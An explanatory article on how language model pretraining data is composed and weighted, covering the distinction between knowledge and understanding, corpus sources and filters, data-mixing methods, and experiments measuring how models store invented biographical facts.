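# Breadth of knowledge and understanding in language models, and how the weighting of training data shapes their outlook

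## How a language model is trained, and what knowledge, understanding and outlook mean

A large language model is a computer program that predicts how a text will continue. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use these models to write their replies. Developers train them on a large share of the world's digitised text, including web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on more than 15 trillion words and parts of words, according to the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026). A person who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would read about three billion words in seventy years.

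A model trained on this scale can recall more information, on more subjects, than any person. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether it understands those subjects. Its training text contains unequal amounts of physics, law, scripture and advertising, and of English and Swahili. These proportions may shape what the model treats as true, right or trustworthy.

### From next-token prediction to an assistant

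Given the unfinished sentence "The tides follow the", a language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next: a high one for "moon", a lower one for "sun" and almost none for "of". To write, the program picks a word according to those probabilities, adds it to the sentence and repeats the process. More precisely, it works with tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most English words are a single token because English makes up so much of the training text, but Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title.

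A language model uses a neural network, a long series of multiplications and additions, to turn the words that go in into the probabilities that come out. The results depend on the network's parameters, which are adjustable numbers. A small model has under a billion of them, and the largest have trillions. The network turns each token into a list of numbers, which each layer then revises based on the tokens before it. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the word "bat" as an example. Its numbers may at first reflect both the animal and the piece of sports equipment, but if "baseball" appears earlier in the text, later layers may remove the part that reflects the animal. Researchers use the term "internal representation" for a pattern of activity inside the model, such as this one, that corresponds to something in the text or the world.

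Before training, the parameters are random and the predictions worthless. The model then works through the corpus, the whole body of training text, and predicts each token from the ones before it. The loss measures how badly it does. For a single token the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If an early version of the model gives "moon" a probability of 0.001, the loss is about 6.9. At 0.5 it is about 0.7, and at 1 it is zero. After each batch of text an algorithm shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the loss smaller. Over N tokens, training reduces the average

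L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(token i | the tokens before it).

Every token counts equally in this sum, so a source that supplies more tokens has more influence on the parameters. Developers set each source's share by deciding how often to draw text from it.

Pretraining, the first and longest stage, trains the model on the full corpus. Most companies keep the details private, but the Allen Institute for AI published every stage of its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that pretraining the 32-billion-parameter model used about 5.5 trillion tokens. Midtraining then used 100 billion tokens that the team had selected to improve mathematics, code and general-knowledge answers, and a short phase on long documents followed. These three stages took about 47 days on up to 1,024 processors. Post-training, which turns the model into an assistant, took about nine days.

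The term "midtraining" is recent, and *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that it has no standard definition. The paper uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training that mixes general text with more specialised material. In *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe its purpose as strengthening particular skills without losing general competence. Many developers treat it as the last part of pretraining.

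The result at this point is a base model, which continues text well but follows instructions poorly. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce a failure in which an early GPT model, asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, produced a request to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. This is a reasonable continuation, since a page with one such exercise may well have another, but it doesn't answer the request.

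Post-training corrects this in several steps. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on tens or hundreds of thousands of requests paired with suitable responses. Next, people or other AI systems compare two answers to the same request, and further training makes answers like the preferred one more likely. Finally, developers train the model on problems with checkable solutions, mostly in mathematics and programming, and reward correct ones. All of these steps adjust parameters that pretraining has already set, so the assistant is a modified base model, and most of what it can recall comes from pretraining.

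The distinction between a base model and an assistant is less clear than the names suggest. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in their midtraining text, so their base model was trained on assistant-style text before post-training began. Comparing such a base model with the assistant built from it won't measure whatever that text contributed.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that the task of predicting the next token tells us little about how a model accomplishes it. They are responding to the deflationary view that a model has merely counted, on an enormous scale, which words follow which, so it can continue "The best pet is a" with "dog" while grasping nothing about pets. A model could complete a sentence about tides with "moon" by using a table of word counts, or by using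 a working picture of the Earth, the moon and the sea, which would also help with sentences that nobody has written yet. Beckmann and Queloz expect to find both sorts of mechanism in the same model, so experiments are needed to determine which one handles a given task.

### Stored knowledge and understanding

A model that correctly completes the sentence about the tides has stored a fact. A model's stored knowledge is the facts that some prompt can recover from its parameters. It excludes whatever the model finds in the prompt or looks up on the web, because reading this information doesn't change the parameters, and the information is gone when the conversation ends.

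Understanding the tides also requires knowing what causes them. The moon pulls harder on the near side of the Earth than on the far side, and the difference stretches the oceans into two bulges, one facing the moon and one opposite. As the Earth turns, most coasts pass through both in a little over a day. Someone who understands this can work out that on a planet with two moons, each moon would raise its own pair of bulges, and the tides would be large when the moons lined up and smaller when they stood at right angles. They can also reject the explanation that the moon simply lifts the water beneath it, because that would produce only one high tide a day and most coasts have two.

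Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, have long drawn a similar distinction between knowledge and understanding. Knowledge can come in isolated pieces, so a person can know that it is raining and have no idea why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Understanding* (2021) explains that the objects of understanding are more structured. It quotes Jonathan Kvanvig, for whom to understand is to grasp "explanatory and conceptual connections between various pieces of information". Elgin (1999), in *Education and the Advancement of Understanding*, calls understanding holistic because it depends on how a person's commitments fit together into a system whose parts support one another. For that reason, Elgin thinks a list of facts that every fourth-grader should know is "slightly silly".

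Duncan Pritchard's *Seeing It for Oneself* (2016) considers someone who learns from a reliable source that the moon's gravity causes the tides. This person knows why the tides rise in the sense that they can name the cause, but they would naturally go on to ask how the cause produces the effect. So even "the tides rise because of the moon's gravity" may be only stored knowledge.

Alison Hills puts the difference in terms of ability. Someone can accept an explanation on another person's word and have only a dim sense of how the reason supports the conclusion. On Hills's view, that person lacks cognitive control, which is the ability to work with the relation between reason and conclusion and draw further inferences from it. This matters more for language models than for people. A model has been trained on a great many explanations of the tides and can reproduce a good one, so a good explanation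 is weak evidence that it understands them, and asking about an unfamiliar case is a better test.

Some philosophers doubt that these abilities distinguish understanding from knowledge. Emily Sullivan points out that ordinary knowledge requires abilities too, since I must be able to tell when a traffic light changes to know that it is red. Kareem Khalifa accepts that understanding involves abilities but finds nothing special about them. If they are right, we must distinguish knowledge from understanding in some other way, but the tests are still useful, because neither philosopher denies that a person who understands something can do things with it.

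Understanding also comes in degrees. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, uses the example of why the Earth orbits the Sun. A child who answers that the Sun's gravity is the cause may count as understanding this in a classroom but not in a university seminar, because the seminar's standard is higher. A simple yes or no to whether language models understand is therefore likely to hide a disagreement about the standard.

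### Four abilities to test

These accounts yield four abilities that experimenters can look for in a model.

If understanding lies in connections, a model that understands should be able to combine facts it learned separately. For example, it might learn from one text that the moon's pull raises the tides, and from another that the moon is slowly moving away from the Earth. If it connects these facts, it can infer that the moon's tides are weakening, even if no document in its corpus mentions this.

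It should also be able to model a domain. The philosopher Stephen Grimm compares understanding to a map of what depends on what, which lets a person change one value and anticipate how the others will change. Adding a second moon is a change of this kind. In neuroscience, Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2026) present a similar idea in *What Does It Mean to Understand Language?* They distinguish a shallow understanding of language, which amounts to knowing how people talk about things, from a deep one, which builds a mental model of the situation a text describes. They argue that the brain's language areas achieve only shallow understanding and pass information to other areas for deep understanding. Their clearest example of a system with only shallow understanding is early text-only models such as GPT-2, though they add that researchers have not agreed how much meaning the statistics of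 language can capture.

Using a concept consistently is a less demanding requirement, but all the others depend on it. Beckmann and Queloz arrange understanding in three tiers, with concepts at the bottom, then facts about the state of the world, then principles that unify many facts. On their account, having a concept means connecting the different descriptions and appearances of one thing, so one would expect consistent use to follow. For example, a neap tide is the weak tide that occurs around the half moon. A model that recites this definition but then predicts a neap tide for the night of a full moon has stored the definition without having the concept.

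The remaining ability is to go beyond what was in the text. Elgin and others hold that people who grasp how things are connected can apply their understanding to new cases, as a mechanic who understands engines can make sense of one from an unfamiliar manufacturer. It is hard to establish that a case is new to a language model. Somebody has very probably written about planets with two moons, so a correct answer about them may come from memory. In the most demanding version of the test, the model has to produce something that nobody knew.

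People also disagree about whether a system with all four abilities would understand, or would still lack something, such as experience of the sea.

### Outlook, and why it belongs with knowledge

Suppose a town asks an assistant whether to dam its estuary to generate electricity from the tides. The dam would provide clean power but flood mudflats where migrating birds feed. Besides the facts about tides, the answer depends on how much the birds matter compared with the power, whether large engineering projects usually deliver the promised benefits, and whether the engineers' forecast deserves more trust than the local fishermen's. A model's outlook is the stable pattern in its answers to such questions about what the world is like, what is right and whom to believe. One reply is not enough to show an outlook, because the pattern has to hold when the question is repeated and reworded.

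In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) use "worldview" for much the same thing as outlook, defining it as beliefs about what reality is and how it works. They distinguish it from a persona, the character that a model adopts. Two assistants can be equally polite and helpful but differ over whether people are basically good or selfish. If a user asks whether to give an unkind friend another chance, one may encourage forgiveness and the other may advise caution. In their sense, a model believes something to the extent that treating it as a believer helps to explain and predict what it does. This leaves open whether models have beliefs as people do, and a model can have an outlook either way.

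A language model gets both its knowledge and its outlook from predicting text. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a sentence about the author of *A Room of One's Own*, from which a model can learn the name Virginia Woolf. Another of their examples begins "The professor said that" and continues with "he", and a model trained on many such sentences can come to associate professors with men. Training uses the same loss formula in both cases and adjusts the same parameters. It does not distinguish facts from the habits of the people who wrote the text, who come disproportionately from the United States and other developed countries. Later training can shift the model's outlook. When Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave a psychological survey to a Llama base model and its post-trained version, the post-trained version's answers described the world as less good and less safe.

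How well a model understands a subject also affects how much its views depend on repetition. If a corpus repeats a false account of the tides often enough, reproducing that account lowers the loss. A model that connects facts could detect the error, because the account implies one high tide a day and the tide tables list two, but a model that only stores what it has read has no basis for doing so. There is no such table for the dam across the estuary, so the proportions of the training text probably matter more there.

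## What training corpora contain and how their parts are weighted

The training corpora that outsiders can inspect consist mostly of freely accessible web pages, most of them in English. They are narrower than the full breadth of human knowledge, which people sometimes say language models learn from.

### What an open corpus contains

According to Ettinger and colleagues, web pages supply 76.1% of the tokens in the Olmo 3 pretraining corpus, and academic PDFs supply 13.6%. Computer code makes up another 6.9%, web pages about mathematics 2.6%, and papers from the preprint server arXiv 0.9%. Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks contribute 0.04%, or about one token in 2,400.

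The web pages come from Common Crawl, a non-profit that regularly copies a large part of the public web. The Olmo team began with 252.6 billion documents. It removed spam, adult content, very short or repetitive documents and everything that wasn't in English, which left 38.8 billion. Deleting duplicates reduced the number to 9.7 billion, and about 3.2 billion of those went into the final mix.

The previous model, Olmo 2, was trained on an even larger share of web text, over 95%, with under 0.1% from Wikipedia. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists its other sources, which were also papers, mathematics and code. Two other open models fall between the two Olmo models, with web pages making up 79.8% of the text for SmolLM3 and 92.6% for Marin, according to *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026).

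A developer building a model for a particular use can depart far from this pattern. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes Laguna XS.2, a model for programming. Only 25.2% of its pretraining text came from the general web, while 30.6% was raw code and 25.4% was machine-written text or text about code. Academic papers made up 1.1% and books 0.7%.

The amount of text varies as much between languages as between sources. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4*, set out to build a Japanese model and gathered as much Japanese text as they could, along with English, Chinese, Korean and code. When they drew from every source in proportion to its size, 91.1% of the text was English and 3.5% Japanese. Quantity is also a poor guide to importance within the Japanese text, which includes 60.8 billion tokens of patents but only 1.1 billion of Wikipedia, 0.7 billion of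 parliamentary minutes and 0.1 billion from a library of out-of-copyright books.

The people who write the English web are an unrepresentative sample of English speakers. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) covers 10.3 million websites that have a page describing their creators. Organisations ran three-quarters of these sites, and most of the sites whose location could be identified were in the United States or the United Kingdom. Among individuals, the most common occupations were in the arts, design, entertainment, sport and media.

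### What is missing

A corpus of this kind covers almost every subject that people write about in English, but it contains only what someone wrote down and a program could copy.

People speak about 7,000 languages, and most of these have little written text, online or on paper. The Olmo 3 team kept only English, and the LLM-jp-4 corpus covers four languages. If a healer speaks a language with no websites, the healer's knowledge of local plants reaches models trained on these corpora only if someone has described it in one of the languages the developers kept. Major languages can be thinly covered too. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) built the model described in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* partly because they consider German underrepresented relative to its economic and scientific weight.

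Much scholarship sits behind paywalls, which the Olmo team did not bypass when it collected academic PDFs. The team also deleted documents containing private information that nobody meant to publish, such as bank statements. Other knowledge never appears online, including failed experiments recorded in laboratory notebooks and the internal reports of engineering firms. Developers can buy licences for some unpublished or paywalled text, but only if its owners agree to sell them.

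Practical skill is harder to collect because much of it was never put into words. A pottery manual explains that clay is ready for trimming when it is firm but still slightly damp. A potter learns what that means by pressing a thumb into a few hundred pots. Filtering widens this gap. Among the pages that common filters removed from fashion sites and online shops, Lucy and colleagues found short lists of product names from pages whose original content had probably been pictures. Sites about photography and art also lost many pages. Many commercial models now train on images and sound as well as text, so they miss less of what can be seen or heard, but their training data still doesn't record how clay feels.

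### How much developers disclose

All these figures come from the few developers who chose to publish them. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation of 41 model releases against 24 criteria for disclosure about pretraining. Only three releases met the criterion for describing the corpus by subject or type of text, and two met the criterion for languages. Of the 27 releases that offered the finished model for download but little of the material behind it, 23 gave the size of the corpus, but none met the criterion for subject or type.

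The strict criteria gave no credit for partial information. Even so, disclosure often declined from one version of a model to the next. Across 24 such comparisons, the total score fell in 11 and rose in six. Meta, for example, listed the sources for its first Llama model and the share of each, but later Llama reports list only broad categories.

Islam and Zaman left out models that cannot be downloaded, such as GPT, Claude and Gemini. Lucy and colleagues tried to reproduce well-known developers' filters but found some descriptions too vague to follow and others missing, and cited OpenAI's 2023 report as an example. Nobody outside these companies can therefore say what share of their training text is law, medicine or fiction. The Olmo figures are the best available guide, but a company's mix can be very different, as with Laguna XS.2. Fuller disclosure is possible, since Droste and colleagues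 list every source with its size and how many times the model was trained on it, including sources they considered and left out.

### Four ways to give a discipline more weight

A developer who wants a model to know more chemistry can add chemistry texts to the corpus, remove other texts, repeat the chemistry texts, or save them for the end of training.

Someone has to find and convert text before it can be added to a training corpus. For Olmo 3, the team replaced an older collection of academic papers with 972 billion tokens of text extracted from PDFs. Liu and colleagues, who also used the older collection, counted about 60 billion tokens in it.

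Removing text increases the share of the text that remains. Liu and colleagues discarded 8.9 trillion tokens of low-scoring English web pages, about half of everything they had collected. This removal alone would nearly double the share of every other source.

To see the effect of repetition, we need the data weight, which is the probability that the next piece of training text comes from a given part of the corpus. Let w_k be the data weight of part k, with all the weights adding up to 1, and let p_k(x) be the probability of picking the passage x when drawing from part k alone. The probability that the model reads x next is then

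p(x) = Σ w_k p_k(x).

Yuan, Lei and colleagues (2026) show in *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* that the same weights apply to the loss. Doubling the weight of chemistry therefore makes chemistry mistakes count twice as much.

Suppose a corpus has 950 billion tokens of web pages, 40 billion of papers and 10 billion of encyclopedia articles, and a developer trains a model for 1,000 billion tokens. If each part's weight equaled its share of the corpus, the model would be trained on every token once. The developer instead chooses weights of 0.80 for web pages, 0.15 for papers and 0.05 for encyclopedia articles.

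| Part | Size (billion tokens) | Data weight | Tokens read (billion) | Times read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 950 | 0.80 | 800 | 0.84 |
| Papers | 40 | 0.15 | 150 | 3.75 |
| Encyclopedia | 10 | 0.05 | 50 | 5 |

The number of times a model trains on each part of the corpus is the part's weight times the length of training, divided by the part's size. The model trains on a sentence from the encyclopedia about six times as often as on a sentence from the web, so it is more likely to memorize the encyclopedia sentence. Web pages still supply 80% of the training text.

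Upsampling part of a corpus means giving it more weight than its size alone would. The same division, applied to the Olmo 3 figures, shows which parts its developers upsampled. They trained the model on the mathematical web pages about 4.5 times and on the code about 3 times. They trained it on the general web pages 0.55 times, since they used only some of them, and on Wikipedia 0.68 times. Liu and colleagues instead put Wikipedia in their most heavily repeated group.

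*Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026), which describes the method behind the Olmo 3 mix, cites earlier evidence that a model can read text up to four times with almost no loss of benefit, after which the returns diminish. In the paper's example, a developer wants 40% code when code is only 5% of the available text. If the model trains on as much text as the corpus contains, it would have to read the code eight times. Developers therefore cannot give a small discipline whatever weight they like unless someone finds or generates more text about it.

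Placing data late in training partly overcomes this limit. The Olmo team's set of mathematics problems, with 10.7 billion tokens, would have been less than 0.2% of the main pretraining corpus, but it was 10.7% of the 100-billion-token midtraining phase. Mathematics as a whole made up about 19% of that phase and code 20%. The phase also included questions and answers that the team had generated from Wikipedia, so some encyclopedic material appeared again in another form.

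Developers also shrink the adjustments to the parameters near the end of training, and little text comes afterwards to overwrite what the model has just learned. It is hard to say how much of the benefit comes from the text itself. Droste and colleagues saw the loss fall sharply when they moved to more selective text, with German raised to 15.3% of the pool, but they began shrinking the adjustments at the same time. Liu and colleagues saw test scores jump when they shrank the adjustments without changing the text, so the text probably doesn't explain the whole improvement.

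### How developers choose the weights

The oldest method is to choose the weights by hand. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes several common rules. A developer can weight each part by its size, weight all parts equally, or upsample reputable sources such as Wikipedia. Developers of multilingual models often compromise between the first two rules by setting each part's weight in proportion to q_k^(1/T), where q_k is part k's share of the corpus. At T = 1 the weights match the shares, and as T grows they become more equal. The multilingual models XLM-R and mT5 used T = 3.33. In the Japanese project's corpus, where English outweighed Japanese by 26 to 1, that value would reduce the ratio to about 2.7 to 1.

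Liu and colleagues chose weights by hand and tested them. They tried 13 combinations, giving each source a multiplier of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8. For each combination, they trained a model with 7.7 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens, then compared the models on tests in Japanese. The best combination gave a multiplier of 8 to books, papers, encyclopedias, mathematics and code, 4 to the largest collections of Japanese web pages, and 1 to Chinese and Korean web pages. Based on the source sizes the team lists, these multipliers raise Japanese from 3.5% of the text to about 16%.

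DoReMi, a method that Xie and colleagues published in 2023, replaces this judgement with a calculation. The developer first trains a small reference model on the corpus with ordinary weights. A second small model then trains on the same corpus while an algorithm adjusts the weights. At each step the algorithm works out the excess loss for each part, which is the second model's loss minus the reference model's loss, and moves weight towards the parts where the excess is largest. In symbols, it looks for

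min over θ, max over w, of Σ w_k [L_k(θ) − L_k(reference)],

where θ stands for the second model's parameters and L_k for the loss per token on part k. The maximum over w puts the weight on the worst case, and the minimum over θ trains the model to do well even there. The developer averages the weights over the whole run and uses the result to train the large model.

DoReMi subtracts the reference model's loss because some text is unpredictable however well a model learns. Suppose the second model has a loss of 3.0 on web comments and 2.5 on papers, while the reference model has 2.9 and 2.1. The comments have the higher loss, but their excess is only 0.1 because the reference model predicts them almost as poorly. The papers have an excess of 0.4, so the second model has more left to learn from them, and DoReMi gives them more weight.

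DoReMi doesn't need test questions, so it has no built-in bias toward subjects people like to test. But when Yuan and colleagues plotted its weights during training, they found large swings from step to step, because the model sees each passage only once and a single batch may be unusually hard or easy. They argue that the method may need to go through almost the entire corpus before the average settles, which would take a lot of compute.

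Poolside, like the Olmo team, uses many small trial models instead. It had designed the mix for an earlier model by hand, and found that this repeated the sources it valued most too often and divided the rest of the training badly. Its new method, AutoMixer, starts from a hand-made mix of more than 50 groups of data and generates variations on it. Poolside trains about 60 models of roughly half a billion parameters, each on 60 billion tokens of a different variation, and tests them all on coding, mathematical reasoning, science, common sense and general knowledge.

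The results form a list of mixes and scores, to which Poolside fits a separate predictor for each ability. A predictor estimates the score that any mix would get, including mixes that nobody has tried. The final step is to find the weights w that maximise

Σ a_j f_j(w) − λ D(w, w_0).

Here f_j(w) is the predicted score on ability j, and a_j is the importance Poolside attaches to that ability. D measures how far the mix has moved from the hand-made one, w_0, and λ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Without the penalty, small errors in the predictor could lead the calculation to put most of the weight on a few sources.

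This approach assumes that a mix that works in a small model will also work in a large one. The evidence only partly supports this. In *Olmix*, Chen and colleagues found that models with 30 million parameters ranked mixes in nearly the same order as models with a billion, with a rank correlation of 0.90. For models with a million parameters, the correlation fell to 0.73. But the largest Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters, far more than the models in this comparison. Yuan and colleagues, who propose a competing method, found that the ranking of some sources reversed when they trained on ten times as much data.

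Developers accept this uncertainty because a good mix can shorten training. A model trained on Chen and colleagues' best mix took a third as many steps to match the test performance of one trained on an unweighted corpus.

### Which disciplines gain

When weights are fitted to test scores, the choice of tests determines which subjects are favored. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Organize the Web*. They sorted web pages into 24 topics, such as health and politics, and 24 formats, such as tutorials and academic writing. They then trained 512 small models on different mixes and calculated the best mix for each of two popular tests. MMLU consists of exam questions in many academic and professional subjects, and HellaSwag requires choosing the most sensible continuation of an everyday description.

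For MMLU, the calculation raised the weight of science and technology most, followed by history and health, while for HellaSwag it raised home and hobbies, fashion and beauty, and tutorials. Neither mix represents human knowledge better than the other, and if a developer used only one of the tests, the choice of test would change what the model learned.

In practice the tests lean towards mathematics and programming. Chen and colleagues used 52 tasks in mathematics, code and common-sense questions. The Olmo team's mix strongly favours web pages about science, mathematics, technology and software. It improved the average result compared with an unweighted corpus, although results on 13 of 54 tasks got slightly worse. When the team changed the tests to emphasise coding, mathematics or question answering, the calculated mix changed to suit them.

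Literature is one subject that these tests barely reward. Chen and colleagues varied how many times a model may read the same text. Under a strict limit, literature had a fairly large share. As they relaxed the limit, software pages gained weight and literature lost it, which suggests that the calculation had given literature most of its earlier share only because there wasn't enough software text. Because the weights must add up to 1, the share of any subject outside the tests shrinks when the shares of the tested subjects grow.

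AutoMixer produced a similar trade-off. In a trial with a three-billion-parameter model, the new mix raised scores by 43% on one programming test and 41% on a set of school mathematics problems, relative to the hand-made mix. Scores also rose on programming and mathematics tests that were not used to choose the weights, so the gains were not limited to the tests the mix was tuned on. Scores fell on four tests that Poolside groups under common sense, by less than 2% on three of them and by 6.8% on the other. Poolside found this unsurprising given its goals.

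Developers can also favour code on their own judgement when test results don't clearly support adding it. Partway through training, Liu and colleagues considered five changes to their corpus, including more mathematics, newer code and more Japanese documents with tables. Only the added mathematics clearly improved the average score on either of their two sets of tests. Along with the mathematics, they adopted the newer code but not the Japanese documents. They chose the code partly because it seemed to help with some individual tasks and partly because researchers now emphasise coding more when they evaluate models.

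### Quality classifiers

When developers weight training data by source or topic, a careful explanation of vaccines and a page of vitamin advertising can get the same weight because both are about health. To separate them, developers score each document with a small model called a quality classifier. They discard documents with low scores and often repeat those with high ones.

A widely used method of selecting educational web pages produced the FineWeb-Edu collection. Its developers asked a large language model, Llama 3 70B, to rate the educational value of a sample of pages, then trained a much smaller model to imitate the ratings at low cost. Liu and colleagues repeated the procedure with another large model because the Llama licence restricts how developers may use the model's output. They labelled 450,000 documents and used the resulting classifier to score 24.5 billion. They multiplied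 the weight of English pages by 4 if they scored at least 2, by 1 if they scored between 1 and 2, and by 0 if they scored below 1.

"Quality" here means whatever the classifier's examples had in common. For FineWeb-Edu, it is educational value as rated by one language model. The Olmo team gave its classifier conversations with AI assistants and answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations as examples of good text, and ordinary web pages as examples of bad text. A page can score poorly because it is a poem or a court transcript. Classifiers also make mistakes by their developers' own standards. When Poolside replaced its older rules and classifiers with a score based on several properties, it recovered about 34% of the high-quality documents that the old ones had excluded.

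A classifier that scores documents one at a time still changes a corpus's balance of subjects, because documents on some subjects tend to score higher. Wettig and colleagues found that the FineWeb-Edu classifier shifted the corpus towards much the same topics as a mix designed for MMLU. Filtering with it raised a model's score on easy school science questions from 62.2% to 71.9%, while its score on HellaSwag fell from 57.5% to 56.0%. They then gave an unfiltered corpus the same proportions of topics and formats, without scoring individual documents, and this kept up to 84% of the filter's overall gain. Most of the gain therefore came from the choice of subjects and formats rather than from better writing. Copying the proportions worked considerably less well for another classifier, trained mainly to recognise text that resembles conversations with GPT-4, so that classifier must be selecting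 for something else about the documents.

Filters also change whose writing a model is trained on. Lucy and colleagues applied ten filters from earlier models to their 10.3 million websites, including classifiers that look for text resembling Wikipedia or books. Some of these classifiers in effect selected by topic, so they removed pages from different occupations at different rates. Simple rules about length, repetition and symbols also affected occupations unevenly. One such set, from DeepMind's Gopher model, removed 42% of the pages from jewellery designers' sites and 16% of those from counsellors' sites. Regions differed less, with the rules removing 31% of pages from East Asia and 26% from Northern Europe. Language filters added to the regional losses. Because they treat each page as being in one language, they can discard English pages from places where people mix English with another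 language.

Developers can correct part of this. The Olmo 3 team sorts web pages by topic before applying its classifier, and sets the weight of each topic separately. In one illustration of its method, the lowest-scoring 40% of pages within a topic are dropped and the top 5% appear seven times in the training data. The classifier then doesn't affect how much of the corpus is about fashion or law. It still determines which writers on fashion are included, and a designer who mostly posts photographs will probably be left out.

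## How weighting decides which facts are stored and recalled

Data weights determine how often a model trains on a fact. Whether the model stores the fact also depends on how many parameters it has and what else it could use them for. This is hard to study with real text, because nobody knows how many facts Wikipedia contains or how many of them a model could guess. Researchers therefore use invented facts instead.

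### Measuring storage with invented biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li (*Physics of Language Models*, 2024) generated biographies of up to 20 million imaginary people. A program picks each person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer at random, then puts them into sentences such as "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996." It has 50 sentence patterns for each attribute and shuffles the sentences, so the same facts recur in different words. A model can't infer Anya's university from her other details, so it can name the university reliably only if it has stored it.

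Random choices also make the amount of information easy to calculate. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. There are 300 universities, so naming the right one takes log₂ 300, or about 8.2 bits. A whole biography contains 47.6 bits, leaving out the name. A model that knows only the list of universities gives each one a probability of 1/300 and has stored none of the 8.2 bits, while a model that gives Anya's university a probability of 1 has stored them all. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore calculate storage from the loss on the words that state the facts and ignore the rest of each sentence. Their measure of capacity per parameter is

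R = N [log₂(N₀/e^a) + log₂(S₀/e^b)] / P.

Here *N* is the number of people and *P* the number of parameters. *N₀* is the number of possible names, 160 million, and *S₀* is the number of possible combinations of attributes, about 2 × 10¹⁴. The model's loss is *a* when it generates a name and *b* when it fills in that person's attributes. If a model has learned a million biographies perfectly, each name contributes about 7.3 bits and each set of attributes the full 47.6 bits, for a total of about 55 million bits.

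After 1,000 exposures to each person's facts, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. This held for models with between a million and 500 million parameters, whether they had many layers or few. At that rate, a model would need about 27 million parameters to store the million biographies. With 100 exposures instead of 1,000, models stored about 1 bit per parameter, so rarer facts needed about twice as many parameters.

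At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain. But this capacity figure is extrapolated from models less than a tenth that size, which were trained only on biographies, with 1,000 exposures to each fact.

A model can store a fact without being able to use it. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this by training models on biographies, fine-tuning them on questions about half the people, and then asking about the other half. Models that had trained on varied biographies of each person could answer most of these questions. In earlier work, they had found that models trained on one fixed biography per person could recite it but answer almost no questions about it. Developers who upsample a source usually repeat its documents word for word, so rewording the documents might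 improve recall more.

### When most of the corpus is junk

Allen-Zhu and Li next made the useful biographies one-eighth of the training text. The rest was biographies of 100 million other people, each of whom appeared too rarely for the model to learn anything about them. Training lasted eight times as long, so each useful biography still appeared 100 times, yet the model stored about 20 times less of the useful information than a model trained on the useful biographies alone. A fact's share of the training text therefore matters, as well as how often it appears.

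More exposures to the useful biographies made up for most of the damage. With 300 exposures to each, the model stored a third as much as the junk-free model had after 100, and with 1,000 exposures it stored about three-quarters as much. When the junk described only the same 1,000 people over and over, it did no harm, because the model could learn those few people quickly and storing them used few of its parameters.

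Labelling the useful text also helped. When the researchers put a special marker at the start of each useful biography, without telling the model what it meant, the loss of capacity shrank from 20-fold to twofold at 100 exposures and disappeared at 300. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that developers could get a similar effect by putting a web address such as wikipedia.org at the start of each document. But the benefit may be smaller with real text, because ordinary web pages also contain things worth learning.

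### A threshold in the data weight

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies with real web text and trained models with between 14 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Raising the biographies' weight could have little effect until it passed a threshold. A 70-million-parameter model learned almost nothing at weights up to 0.25 and improved only above 0.3. A 410-million-parameter model stayed near zero up to 0.3, then reached 80% accuracy at 0.4.

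Longer training did not help the smaller model. At a weight of 0.2, it still recalled almost nothing after training on each biography about 3,000 times. Allen-Zhu and Li's models had needed only 1,000 exposures to fill their capacity.

Gu and colleagues explain this by the model's limited capacity. Capacity used for biographies is unavailable for web text, and training favours whatever division gives the lowest overall loss. They compare this to packing a knapsack with the items that have the most value for the space they take up. Common patterns in web text, such as grammar and widely repeated facts, lower the loss a great deal, while a biography lowers it only in the rare cases where that person comes up.

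To state the condition, let r be the data weight of the biographies and p the frequency of each fact within the biography text. Storing one more bit about the people then lowers the loss on biographies by p. M is the model's total capacity in bits, and s(M) is the amount by which one more bit would lower the loss on web text. An ideal learner stores the most useful web patterns first, so s gets smaller as capacity grows. H is the number of bits in all the biographies together. The learner stores none of the biographies if

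[r/(1 − r)] p < s(M),

and all of them if

[r/(1 − r)] p > s(M − H).

In both conditions, the left side is the benefit of storing one bit of biographical information, adjusted for how much biography and web text the corpus contains. The right side is the benefit of the bit of web information it displaces. The first condition applies to the first biographical bit stored, and the second applies to the last.

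Suppose each fact appears 10 times per million tokens of biography, so p is 10 per million. Let s(M) be 4 per million and s(M − H) be 5 per million.

| Weight of biographies, r | r/(1 − r) | Benefit of a biography bit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 2.5 | below 4, so it stores none |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 4.3 | between 4 and 5, so it stores some |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 6.7 | above 5, so it stores all |

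The learner goes from storing nothing to storing everything between weights of about 0.29 and 0.33. Neither condition includes the length of training, which is consistent with 3,000 exposures not helping.

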